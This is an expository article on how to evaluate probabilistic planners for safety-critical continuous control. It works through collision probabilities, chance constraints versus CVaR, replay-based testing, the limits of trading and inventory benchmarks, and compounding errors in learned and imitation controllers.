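# Evaluating probabilistic planners for safety-critical continuous control

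## What a probabilistic planner is and what evaluating one involves

A probabilistic planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting a distribution over future states instead of a single future. It is usually used for continuous control, in which states and actions are real-valued quantities such as position, speed, torque or dose. Examples include controlling cars, drones, robot arms and insulin pumps. The planner works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state from which it makes the next decision, so small errors carry over into later decisions. Evaluating such a planner means finding out how often and how badly the whole loop of program, machine and surroundings goes wrong, then judging whether that is acceptable for a stated use.

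### One planning cycle

Consider a delivery robot that shares a pavement with pedestrians. It replans 20 times a second and passes each pedestrian with 2 m of clearance. The planner predicts the pedestrian's sideways position at the moment of passing with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose standard deviation is 0.5 m. Contact therefore needs a deviation of 2 m towards the robot, which is four standard deviations, and the probability of that is

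$$\Pr(\text{contact}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{2}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right)\right] \approx 3.2\times 10^{-5},$$

or about 3.2 in 100,000 per pass. The error function, erf, gives the share of a Gaussian that lies within a given distance of its mean; the half is there because a deviation away from the robot does no harm. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to check that a planned motion stays on the right side of a straight boundary. The result is a prediction. Whether real pedestrians deviate that rarely is a question of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

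*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for almost the same job. Each planning cycle starts by estimating the present state. In the trial with a physical robot, a motion-capture system tracked everyone's position, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion) estimated the pedestrians' velocities. The planner extrapolates each pedestrian's path at constant velocity over a 20-step horizon (four seconds in the simulated tests) and places a Gaussian around every predicted position. It then generates 400 candidate command sequences and simulates the robot's path under each.

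A cost function then penalizes paths for leaving the reference line, driving at the wrong speed, turning sharply and risking a collision. The last term requires 8,000 collision probabilities per cycle (400 paths times 20 steps), too many to compute exactly in the time available, so the planner estimates them by scattering 20,000 random points over the relevant area at each step and reusing those points for all 400 paths. A path whose collision probability exceeds the 5% risk limit receives a penalty so large that it has almost no influence on the chosen commands. The planner blends the remaining command sequences, sends the first command to the wheels, keeps the rest as a starting guess for the next cycle and begins again with fresh measurements.

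In 100 simulated runs down a corridor with 12 pedestrians, the robot that planned around a spread of possible pedestrian paths arrived without a collision 98% of the time. A version that used only the pedestrians' average predicted paths did so 43% of the time and was less than a second faster. The simulated pedestrians stepped around the robot, a deliberate mismatch with the planner's forecast, which assumed constant velocity. The physical trial had no collisions, but at 65 seconds it was too short to reveal a failure rate near 3.2 in 100,000.

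### Randomness and ignorance

A standard deviation of 0.5 m can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data would not remove, such as when a pedestrian will stumble or turn towards a shop window. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce, as when the developers have recorded few children or few icy days. Variances of independent errors add, so the 0.5 m could combine 0.4 m from random sway with 0.3 m from uncertainty about the model (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²), and further recordings would reduce only the 0.3 m.

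Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, keep the two apart in their equation of motion,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \theta, w_t),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $w$ noise that takes a new value at every step, and $\theta$ a fixed quantity that the controller does not know. In their test task a simulated robot arm slides a box into a bookcase slot. The arm's cameras locate the slot with a standard deviation of 12 mm, and the clearance is only 8.75 mm a side. But the slot stays where it is. A wrong guess about it is wrong at every step, whereas noise partly cancels, and further images can correct the guess as the arm approaches. The same goes for the delivery robot: if 0.5 m is too small for a wet Saturday night, it is too small for every pass that night, and the failures will come in clusters.

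### The main families of planner

In each cycle, stochastic model predictive control (MPC) solves a constrained optimisation problem to find the sequence of actions that minimises an objective over a short horizon, subject to a cap on the probability of breaking a safety limit. If the system is linear and the noise Gaussian, the cap reduces exactly to a distance constraint, which keeps the system at least a set number of standard deviations from the limit. Crowds are harder because sometimes no path meets the cap. *CoCoNav* (2026), a planner tried on a four-legged robot, deliberately softens the constraint while generating candidate paths, then runs a separate check on the intended path and a contingency path. It also corrects its allowance for forecast error separately for each look-ahead time.

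Sampling-based control replaces the optimiser with mass simulation. The usual algorithm is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the one that Trevisan and colleagues adapted. It perturbs a starting guess at random, simulates each resulting command sequence $V_k$, computes its cost $S_k$ and takes a weighted average:

$$U^* = \sum_k w_k V_k, \qquad w_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{S_k - S_{\min}}{\lambda}\right).$$

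The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost sequences; a sequence whose cost is $5\lambda$ above the lowest gets less than 1% of the best sequence's weight. MPPI needs no derivatives, so it works with simulators and cost functions that are not differentiable, and a graphics processor can run the samples in parallel. *XR-DT* (2025) uses MPPI to steer a robot among pedestrians, with a predictor that outputs several possible paths for each person. However, if half the good sequences pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, their average heads straight for the pedestrian. Trevisan and colleagues concede that they can reject risky samples but cannot guarantee that the averaged plan respects the limit, and they rely on replanning to settle on one side.

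Other planners learn the equations of motion from data. When they search for the action sequence with the best predicted result, they tend to favour sequences whose results the model overestimates. In *Efficient TDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) counter this by averaging predicted returns over an ensemble of separately initialised dynamics models. In one part of training they also subtract a penalty that grows with the ensemble's disagreement, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. With 57% fewer steps of experience, their method matched the final score of the baseline it extends, on benchmarks that measure reward but not safety. *K-PWM* (2026) puts a learned model inside MPPI and penalises each simulated path for the uncertainty that accumulates along it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical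 model that gives a mean and a variance for every prediction, and relies on its closed-form expression for epistemic uncertainty, so it needs no ensemble. In *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026), the controller starts from known physics for another robot's motion and refines the prediction from observations while driving. The hardware trials consisted of overtaking and crossing manoeuvres.

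The remaining family of planners accounts for what the sensors miss. Jamgochian (2024), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguishes outcome uncertainty, where the same action from the same state can have different results, from state uncertainty, where the agent does not know exactly which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models both. The planner maintains a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and grows a tree of possible actions and observations from it. It then executes only the immediate action and repeats the search (*Tru-POMDP*, 2025). With continuous quantities, each node of the tree could have infinitely many branches. *REBA* (2026) represents the belief with weighted samples and describes progressive widening, which adds branches to a node gradually, as a common way to keep the search manageable.

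*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) applies POMDP planning to a car that meets crossing pedestrians whose destinations it cannot observe. The car crashed in 12.4% of simulated scenes and had near misses in 8.0%, the lowest rates among seven methods. The scenes come from situations that a German accident study identified as most critical, so these rates can be used to compare planners but not to estimate crashes per kilometre. Each decision took 161 ms, longer than the 50 ms available to the delivery robot.

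### Two ways to limit risk

A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that a stated bad event occurs. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, write it for a whole planned motion of duration $T$:

$$\Pr\big(x(t)\notin X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for some } t\in[0,T]\big) \le \Delta.$$

The phrase "for some $t$" covers the whole motion, but the 5% limit of Trevisan and colleagues applies to each time step separately. The usual way to bound the risk of the whole motion is to add up the probabilities for each step, but twenty steps at 5% come to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The sum is also often far too pessimistic. A pedestrian who is in the way at one step is probably still there at the next, so, as Frey and colleagues explain, the sum counts the same collision repeatedly. Checking only a few moments can underestimate the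 risk, because the path may cut a corner between two checks. The delivery robot's 3.2 in 100,000 is a probability per pass. Multiplying it by the number of replans in a pass would be a mistake, because replanning 20 times a second does not give the pedestrian 20 independent chances to swerve.

A chance constraint counts bad events without regard to how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst stated fraction of cases. For a loss $Z$ and a level $\beta$, the worst fraction is $1-\beta$ and

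$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the value at risk, the loss at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) labels CVaR by the tail fraction, but notation varies, so "CVaR at 0.05" in one paper can mean the same as "CVaR at 0.95" in another.

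The two measures can rank plans differently on safety. The figures below are invented, and far larger than the delivery robot's, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Impact speed | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 m/s | 90% | 99% |
| Light brush | 0.3 m/s | 10% | 0% |
| Hard collision | 2.0 m/s | 0% | 1% |
| **Probability of contact** | | 10% | 1% |
| **CVaR, worst 5% of cases** | | 0.3 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

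Plan B satisfies a 5% chance constraint on contact, but plan A does not. Plan A has the lower CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. A's worst 5% are all light brushes averaging 0.3 m/s, while B's consist of 1% at 2.0 m/s and 4% with no contact, which average 0.4 m/s. Over the worst 10%, A's average is still 0.3 m/s but B's drops to 0.2 m/s, so the ranking flips.

A suitable CVaR limit implies a chance constraint. Let $M$ be the smallest safety margin along a motion, negative if the motion breaks the safety limit. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(-M)\le 0$, then $\Pr(M\ge 0)\ge\beta$, because the value at risk never exceeds the CVaR. Enwerem and colleagues prove this and also show that replanning over $T$ cycles weakens the guaranteed probability to $1-T(1-\beta)$. At $\beta=0.9$, this bound falls to zero after ten cycles, which is half a second for the delivery robot.

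In a box-stowing task, the controller that limited CVaR over the worst 5% of cases succeeded in 82% of 11 simulated trials and never struck the shelf. When the limit applied to the worst half of cases, success fell to 55%. A chance-constrained controller reached 50%, but it used a single best guess of the slot's position, so the comparison does not show which risk measure is better. The evidence is also thin because the controller drew only 16 samples of the slot's position, which reduced "the worst 5%" to one sample, and because each cycle took about 1.2 s when the arm needed a command every 50 ms. The most telling result is that, under the looser limit, the estimated CVaR stayed on the safe side of zero in a run where the box hit the shelf hard.

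### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system, simulated or real, and recording what happens. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification; NASA describes product verification as proof that an end product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks that both the system and its specification are adequate for real use. SEBoK's *System Verification*, part of a systems-engineering handbook, describes validation as checking that one is working on the right problem. A delivery robot could meet a written limit on contacts with walking adults and still fail validation because the people who wrote the limit didn't consider dogs on leads.

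Research on autonomous systems uses the word "validation" more loosely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, applies "safety validation" to simulation work that searches for any failure, finds the most likely failure or estimates the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also uses "validation" for a wide range of computational methods. Much of this work is verification in the older sense, since it measures a system against a stated requirement.

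An evaluator naturally starts with the safety requirement and the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may work. The evaluator then compares the planner's predicted risks with observed frequencies, searches for failures in simulation and estimates their rate, and proves whatever a mathematical model allows. The remaining steps are to check the simulator itself, test the real machine, add protection while it runs, and decide whether to deploy it.

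NASA tells its engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" of a product reused in a different application, and to put it through the same verification and validation as a newly built one. The same rule applies to a planner that has done well in trading or inventory control and is then used to control a robot.

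## What tests on trading and inventory tasks leave out

Markets and warehouses are convenient places to test a probabilistic planner, because records are plentiful and a bad decision costs only money. In *UAMDP*, Koren, Peretz and colleagues (2025) tested one planner, an Uncertainty-Aware Markov Decision Process, on both. It forecasts a distribution, represents epistemic uncertainty and ranks actions by CVaR, which is much of what a safety engineer would ask for.

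### UAMDP: design and results

UAMDP maintains a belief over hidden parameters $\theta$ of its surroundings. At the start of each episode it draws one value of $\theta$ at random from that belief and plans as if the value were correct, a method known as Thompson sampling. While the belief is wide, the draws differ a lot and the planner tries varied actions; as the belief narrows, its choices settle down. A Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random continuations of each candidate action, then scores the candidates by the CVaR of their simulated returns. After taking the best first action $a_t$, the planner observes the next price or sales figure $x_{t+1}$ and updates the belief by Bayes' rule,

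$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto p(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta)\,b_t(\theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the history so far. Values of $\theta$ that predicted the observation well gain weight.

The trading data cover the S&P 500 index from 2000 to 2024. The planner chose once a day between cash, the index and a bond fund, and paid 0.02% on any change of position. The inventory data consist of 31 million purchases from the clothing retailer H&M between 2018 and 2020, grouped into 25 families of garment. The planner chose how much to reorder, and a simulator charged it for surplus stock and for running out. Training used the first 70% of each record, tuning the next 15% and testing the last 15%. Koren and colleagues compared the planner with agents built on six forecasting models, from ARIMA, a classical statistical method, to PatchTST, a neural network.

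UAMDP had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 1.74, compared with 1.54 for PatchTST, which had the highest ratio of the six methods it was compared with. The maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 5.1% for UAMDP and 12.1% for PatchTST. In the inventory task, the service level, roughly the share of demand met from stock, rose from 92.5% to 96.0%.

Several of the reported results are inconsistent. UAMDP halves the drawdown only relative to PatchTST; the agent that used a Gaussian process had a drawdown of 5.15%, practically the same as UAMDP's. Koren and colleagues call their Sharpe ratio daily, but with roughly Gaussian returns, a daily ratio of 1.74 implies gains on about 96% of days, and they report gains on 56.7%. An annual ratio of 1.74 would imply about 54%, so the label is probably wrong. They claim p < 0.01 for every trading comparison,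 but their significance table has values as high as 0.089. Removing Thompson sampling lowers performance by the same amount as removing CVaR, to three decimal places on both tasks, which seems implausible, and a worked example of the belief update does not follow from its formula. UAMDP may well be better than the alternatives, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge other limits that matter more for physical control. The planner can enforce a chance constraint, which could be used to limit the probability of collisions, but they switched it off in both tasks. It represents its belief with 256 samples and caps the tree search at 128 simulated continuations. If each continuation simulated one pass of the delivery robot, with a contact probability of 3.2 in 100,000, the chance of any contact among the 128 would be about 0.4%. When they extended the planning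 horizon well beyond 64 steps, decisions got worse and the forecasts became visibly overconfident.

Their theoretical guarantee concerns regret, the reward lost relative to an ideal planner. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}_H \le O\left(\sqrt{H\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}+\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{C_2}{L}\right),$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon, $N$ the number of belief samples, $L$ the search depth, $C_1$ and $C_2$ constants, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the numbers of possible states and actions. With real-valued states $|\mathcal S|$ is infinite and the bound promises nothing, so Koren and colleagues offer it only as an idealised finite-state stand-in. The proof also assumes that no single step can gain or lose more than one unit of reward, which makes the worst imaginable accident no worse than a very bad day. They state outright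 that their two domains include no continuous-control or safety-critical environment, such as robotics or power-grid regulation.

### UC-Search: one success and several failures

Wang (2026) reports more guarded results in *UC-Search*. The planner takes forecasts from a fixed model, discards actions that break hard rules, and searches a few steps ahead for the path $p$ with the highest $\hat R(p)-\lambda U(p)$, the predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. It releases the first action only if a certificate passes, and otherwise uses a conservative fallback. A pass means only that the shortened search ranked the first actions as an exhaustive search of the same model would have, so the certificate can pass even when the forecast is badly wrong.

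One public test, a restocking task built on demand series from the M4 forecasting competition, met all of Wang's conditions. All 80 held-out cases passed the certificate. A stricter version, which also requires the uncertainty penalty to change the chosen action, passed in 96.4% of cases overall and in 95.2% for the weakest group of series, just over the 95% threshold. A larger audit with 200 series failed. Tuning set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the penalty, and the method lost to two of its three comparison planners. On another inventory task, the certificate passed in 87.8% of cases and the stricter version in 23.8%. Wang abandoned a delayed-service task because 17 of 48 validation cases had no candidate action that helped.

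Wang describes the calibration on one forecasting task as modest, and warns that UC-Search does not replace domain safety analysis in health, energy, public intervention or even finance, the field closest to the tests.

### Replaying the past

Recorded data can test a new planner fairly if the planner's actions would not have changed the recording. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the condition precise. Split the state into a part $y$ that the agent affects, such as stock on the shelf, and an outside input $\xi$ that it does not, such as demand:

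$$y_{t+1}=f(y_t,a_t,\xi_t),\qquad \xi_t \text{ independent of the agent's actions}.$$

If $f$ is known, anyone can replay the recorded $\xi$ to evaluate any policy. Suppose a shop starts the day with 10 coats, receives 5 and has 12 buyers, which leaves 3. Had it ordered none, it would have sold 10 and turned two buyers away. This calculation is exact because the same 12 buyers would have come either way. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) relies on this property to reuse a retailer's historical data. It also treats prices as an outside input, mainly because the retailer matches its competitors' prices.

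The independence condition can fail even for coats. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) specifies that the independent input is uncensored demand, which is what customers wanted whether or not the shop had it. A till records only sales. If 12 people came for a coat on a day the shop had only 10, the record shows 10, and a planner that stocks 20 gets no credit for the two extra sales it would have made. The H&M data have this gap because they record purchases.

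In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared a replay simulator with a year-long deployment of an ordering policy on about 20,000 products. Real sales matched simulated sales almost one for one (a regression slope of 0.99 to 1.00). For order quantities, the slope was about 0.70, and the simulated orders accounted for only 24% of the variation in real ones. The replay was therefore most accurate about customers' purchases and least accurate about the policy's own orders. Even so, forecasts trained on the replay outperformed forecasts trained on older real data at every horizon.

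Market prices are harder to treat as an outside input, because every purchase uses up someone's offer to sell. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) placed large orders in a replay of one morning's recorded orders. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the remaining orders arrived unchanged. In an interactive market of 100 simple simulated traders, the price settled at a new level, because the large order had changed what the traders held and therefore what they would pay. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain which version is more realistic, since nobody can observe what would have happened in a real market without the order. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) states more firmly that repeated interaction with a fixed price history is not evidence about an interactive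 market.

How pedestrians react to the robot is much of what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who stepped left in the recording may have been reacting to the robot that was there. If the new planner steers the robot elsewhere, the recorded person still steps left, possibly into its path. A replay can therefore show collisions that would not happen and miss others that would.

### Losses, exits and bystanders

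Performance measures for trading and inventory tasks let good results offset bad ones. A trader who loses 5% needs a gain of about 5.3% to recover, and can halve the position in the meantime. The Sharpe ratio averages good days with bad ones, and a service level of 96% leaves 4% of demand unmet, which a clothing shop can tolerate. A robot that passed only 96% of pedestrians safely would be unacceptable, because safe passes do not make up for an injury. CVaR does not automatically fix this. UAMDP adds up the rewards over the planning horizon before averaging the worst totals, so a gain at one step can cancel a loss at another.

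UAMDP could also move into cash on any day at a cost of 0.02%, which limits the damage from a bad forecast if the planner detects the danger in time. An aeroplane has no equivalent, because it needs airspeed to stay up. An insulin pump can stop, but hours without insulin harm the patient, and stopping can't undo a dose already given. The delivery robot needs some distance to brake, and people can trip over it once it has stopped. The conservative fallback that Wang requires of UC-Search is easy to find in a warehouse, where the planner can place the usual order or none. In physical control, the fallback is itself a manoeuvre that can fail, so it needs its own tests.

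Trading and inventory tasks also often differ from safety-critical control in who is harmed. In the trading test, losses fall on the portfolio's owner, who accepted the risk and keeps any gains. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot never accepted the risk and doesn't benefit from the delivery. The H&M simulator counts a stock-out as a loss to the shop but ignores the customer's inconvenience. A robot's reward function written the same way would include the repair bill but omit the pedestrian's injury.

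### Deadlines and rare failures

In a replay, the market data does not advance while the planner computes. Koren and colleagues attribute their limits on samples and continuations to real-time constraints, yet they list sub-second computation as future work. The delivery robot has 50 ms per decision, and if the planner is late, the wheels keep following the previous command. The overconfidence appears beyond 64 steps, which is about three months of trading days but only 3.2 seconds of the robot's planning cycles. That threshold would not carry over unchanged, since it depends on how quickly errors compound in each system.

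The final 15% of a 25-year record contains roughly 940 trading days, enough to study the worst 5% (47 days). An event with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 per day would occur 0.03 times on average in such a test, or about once in 124 years of trading. The UAMDP results provide no direct evidence about events that rare.

### From a 95% interval to a collision

A small error in a forecast interval can mean a large error further into the tails of the distribution. On the S&P 500, UAMDP scored best of the seven models on a measure of overall forecast quality, but its 95% intervals had the lowest coverage, containing 90.2% of outcomes.

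Suppose the forecasts were Gaussian and correctly centred but too narrow. A 95% interval extends 1.96 stated standard deviations either side of the mean, whereas 90.2% of a Gaussian lies within about 1.65 true ones. The true spread is then

$$\frac{1.96}{1.65}\approx 1.18$$

times the stated spread. If the delivery robot's forecasts had the same fault, the pedestrian's true standard deviation would be 0.59 m instead of 0.5 m. The 2 m of clearance would shrink from four standard deviations to about 3.4, and the probability of contact would rise from 3.2 to about 37 in 100,000 per pass. An interval that misses its target by less than five percentage points thus hides a roughly twelvefold increase in risk.

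Treating the forecast as a Gaussian of the wrong width probably understates the problem. The wrong width would also have reduced the coverage of the 80% intervals to about 72%, but they covered 80.8%, so the middle of the forecast was about right and the tails were too thin. Both coverage figures fit, for example, a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell shape with much heavier tails. With that curve, the robot's probability of contact would be about 1.3%, or 1,300 in 100,000. This is not a prediction about pedestrians, whose movements need not resemble share prices. But contact probabilities of 37 and 1,300 in 100,000 are both compatible with the same 90.2% coverage, so checking a 95% interval cannot establish how likely events four standard deviations out are.

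### The case for the financial tests

Traders could fairly object that all this makes their work sound tamer than it is. Large orders do move prices, by an amount that follows a well-supported formula. As Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, state it, the expected price change is

$$I(Q)=Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ the average daily volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility and $Y$ a constant between about 0.5 and 1. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) confirms the square root with eight years of Tokyo data and about 100 million large orders. With $Y=1$ and a volatility of 1%, an order for just 0.04% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.02%, as much as the entire trading cost in the UAMDP test. When Abbade and Costa replaced a flat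 fee with a cost that grows with order size, the return of one learning algorithm fell from 34% to 25% and that of another rose from 24% to 30%, which reversed their order.

Financial researchers have also documented how much replays overstate a strategy's returns. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), the replay beat the real account by 25.8 percentage points, partly because of unfilled orders and leftover holdings. A five-year test in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) returned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution and risk controls. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the two best methods on 2025 data gained 71.7% and 62.9% on that data but lost 8.8% and 33.2% when they traded simulated money at live prices in the summer of 2026. Replays of the same months also produced losses, so the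 main cause was a change in the market.

Financial failures can also be fast or unrecoverable. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. In the 2025 tests by Yu and colleagues, one trading agent fell 96.9% from its peak and would have had to multiply its remaining money by 32 to recover. Some inventory shortages can be fatal. Blood platelets keep for only about a week, so a hospital cannot stockpile them, and a bleeding patient cannot wait for the next delivery. Some medicines present the same problem.

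### Differences of kind and of degree

These objections show that several of the differences are differences of degree. A replay's validity depends on how strongly the surroundings react, and a big order in a thinly traded share may provoke more reaction than a robot in an empty street. Some trading firms face tighter deadlines than any delivery robot. Rarity also differs in degree, but the gap is large enough that a test adequate for one purpose is nearly useless for the other.

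Money can make up for a financial loss, even one that falls on a third party, but driving safely past other pedestrians cannot make up for injuring one. This difference in kind depends on the harm, not the industry. Ordering clothing carries financial risk, as trading shares does, but a shortage of platelets can harm patients. A planner that orders platelets therefore needs a safety evaluation, as one that controls an aircraft does, even if its code is identical to that of a planner that orders coats.

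An aircraft in flight also differs in kind from a trading task because it has no safe option comparable to holding cash. For the delivery robot, the difference is closer to one of degree. It can stop, but how safe this is depends on its braking distance and on who is walking behind it.

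## How small errors grow in continuous physical control

A machine that cannot stop safely keeps moving while its planner makes small errors, and those errors either fade or build up. A one-line system shows the difference:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+0.01.$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the intended path, which starts at zero. The system multiplies any existing deviation by $a$ at each step, and a fresh error of 0.01 comes on top. After $T$ steps,

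$$x_T=0.01\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{T-1})=0.01\,\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}.$$

After 50 steps (2.5 seconds for the delivery robot), the deviation is about 0.1 if $a=0.9$ and about 11.6 if $a=1.1$. Old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added when $a=0.9$, but when $a=1.1$ the first error alone has grown from 0.01 to more than 1.

### Stability and feedback

A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies out, as when a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A broom balanced on a fingertip is unstable. Feedback, in which the action depends on the measured state, can stabilize an unstable system or destabilize a stable one. Suppose $a=1.1$ and the controller applies a correction of $-0.3x$ to a deviation $x$. The factor drops to 0.8 and the deviation settles at 0.05. But a controller that adds $0.2x$ to a system with $a=0.9$ raises the factor to 1.1. Engineers call a system open-loop stable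 if deviations die out without correction, and closed-loop stable if they die out with the controller running.

The same sum limits how far a learned model's forecasts can drift. To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model, so from the second step on the model starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose no single prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, and the model never multiplies the distance between two states by more than $L$. Then, as *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves,

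$$\text{error after } K \text{ steps}\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, $L=1.1$ and $K=50$, the limit is again 11.6. This is a ceiling, and real forecasts may drift much less.

Training a model on longer sequences doesn't always stop the drift. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) found that the error of one model trained this way still grew steadily on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Adding a constraint on the model's internal representation kept the error bounded. Somalwar (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, notes that predicting each future step directly, without feeding predictions back into the model, partly avoids the problem. Errors compound most in long forecasts, which may be why UAMDP became overconfident at long horizons. Replanning restarts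 the forecast from a new measurement, but it cannot stabilise a machine whose controller pushes it the wrong way.

### Learning from an expert's demonstrations

A learned controller can push the wrong way even on a task that looks easy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It does not know the equations of motion and cannot try anything out. The theorem has three further conditions:

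- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. Both the expert's actions and the system's response vary smoothly, without jumps or kinks.
- The system is stable with and without the expert in control. For constants $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$, any two trajectories $x,x'$ with actions $u,u'$ satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

 so the effect of any past difference shrinks exponentially.
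- The learned policy (the rule that maps states to actions) is simple. It uses only the present state, its average action varies smoothly, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

Some tasks of this kind allow a learner to match the expert on the expert's own data to within an error of order $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ describe how smooth and how high-dimensional the function to be learned is. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one such task has

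$$\text{execution error}\ge C_2\min\left\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Execution error is the extra cost the learned policy incurs, compared with the expert, when it is in control. $L$ and $M$ limit the policy's slope and curvature, and $C_2$ is a constant. Over 200 steps, or ten seconds for the delivery robot, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000, although the second term caps the error. The theorem shows that hard tasks exist, but not how common they are.

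If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^H$ and no algorithm can avoid it, even if its policy is not smooth, is random or uses the whole history. At that rate, an error of one in a billion grows to order one in about 30 steps. This result requires a high-dimensional state, with at least 37 dimensions for a 50-step task.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained a neural network on one of the hard but stable tasks. Its error on held-out expert data fell throughout training, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system was stable when left alone.

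Errors grow more slowly with discrete actions because a learner can copy the expert's actions exactly. Suppose the learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $p$ at each step, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. Over $H$ steps it makes about $Hp$ mistakes, each affecting at most $H$ steps, so the extra penalty is at most about $H^2p$. For 50 steps and $p=0.0001$, this bound is 0.25. But a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so $p$ is nearly 1 and the bound is useless. Rounding angles to a grid does not help, because the rounding error can also grow exponentially.

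### Two systems that need opposite corrections

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one dimension, the idea is

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $\rho$ is now greater than 1, say 1.1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The learner does not know which. If it answers a deviation $x$ with $u=kx$, the deviation gets multiplied by $1.1+k$ or by $-1.1+k$. Choosing $k=-1.1$ removes it completely in one case and more than doubles it in the other. Choosing $k=0$ leaves a growth factor of 1.1 in both, and no other $k$ has a better worst case. The learner's first small copying error then grows exponentially.

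That version is unstable without control. The full proof uses two stable two-dimensional systems, where doing nothing would be safe but would not imitate the expert. The demonstrations show how the expert acts in one direction, and copying those actions cancels a coupling that keeps one of the systems stable. The expert never strays in the other direction, so the learner has to guess the correction, and any guess makes at least one system unstable.

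Only part of this applies to planners. A planner that knows the equations of motion can discard every unstable policy, which removes the exponential growth. A planner that learned those equations only from expert recordings has the same problem as the imitator, because recordings of a driver who never skids contain little about how the car skids. The result for unstable systems covers such planners, but the result for stable systems may not, because a planner that switches abruptly between passing on the left and on the right is not smooth. Neither result covers a planner that gathers more data by trial and error before deployment. A planner that corrects its model while running relies on the history, so only the result for unstable systems covers it. In the one-dimensional example, a controller that remembers one step can work out $\xi$ and cancel the deviation, but in the worst unstable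 systems with many dimensions, even remembering the whole history does not prevent the exponential growth.

Any planner's accuracy on recordings of an expert is weak evidence that it will control a system safely, because its actions will lead to states that the expert avoided.

### Action chunks and deliberate noise

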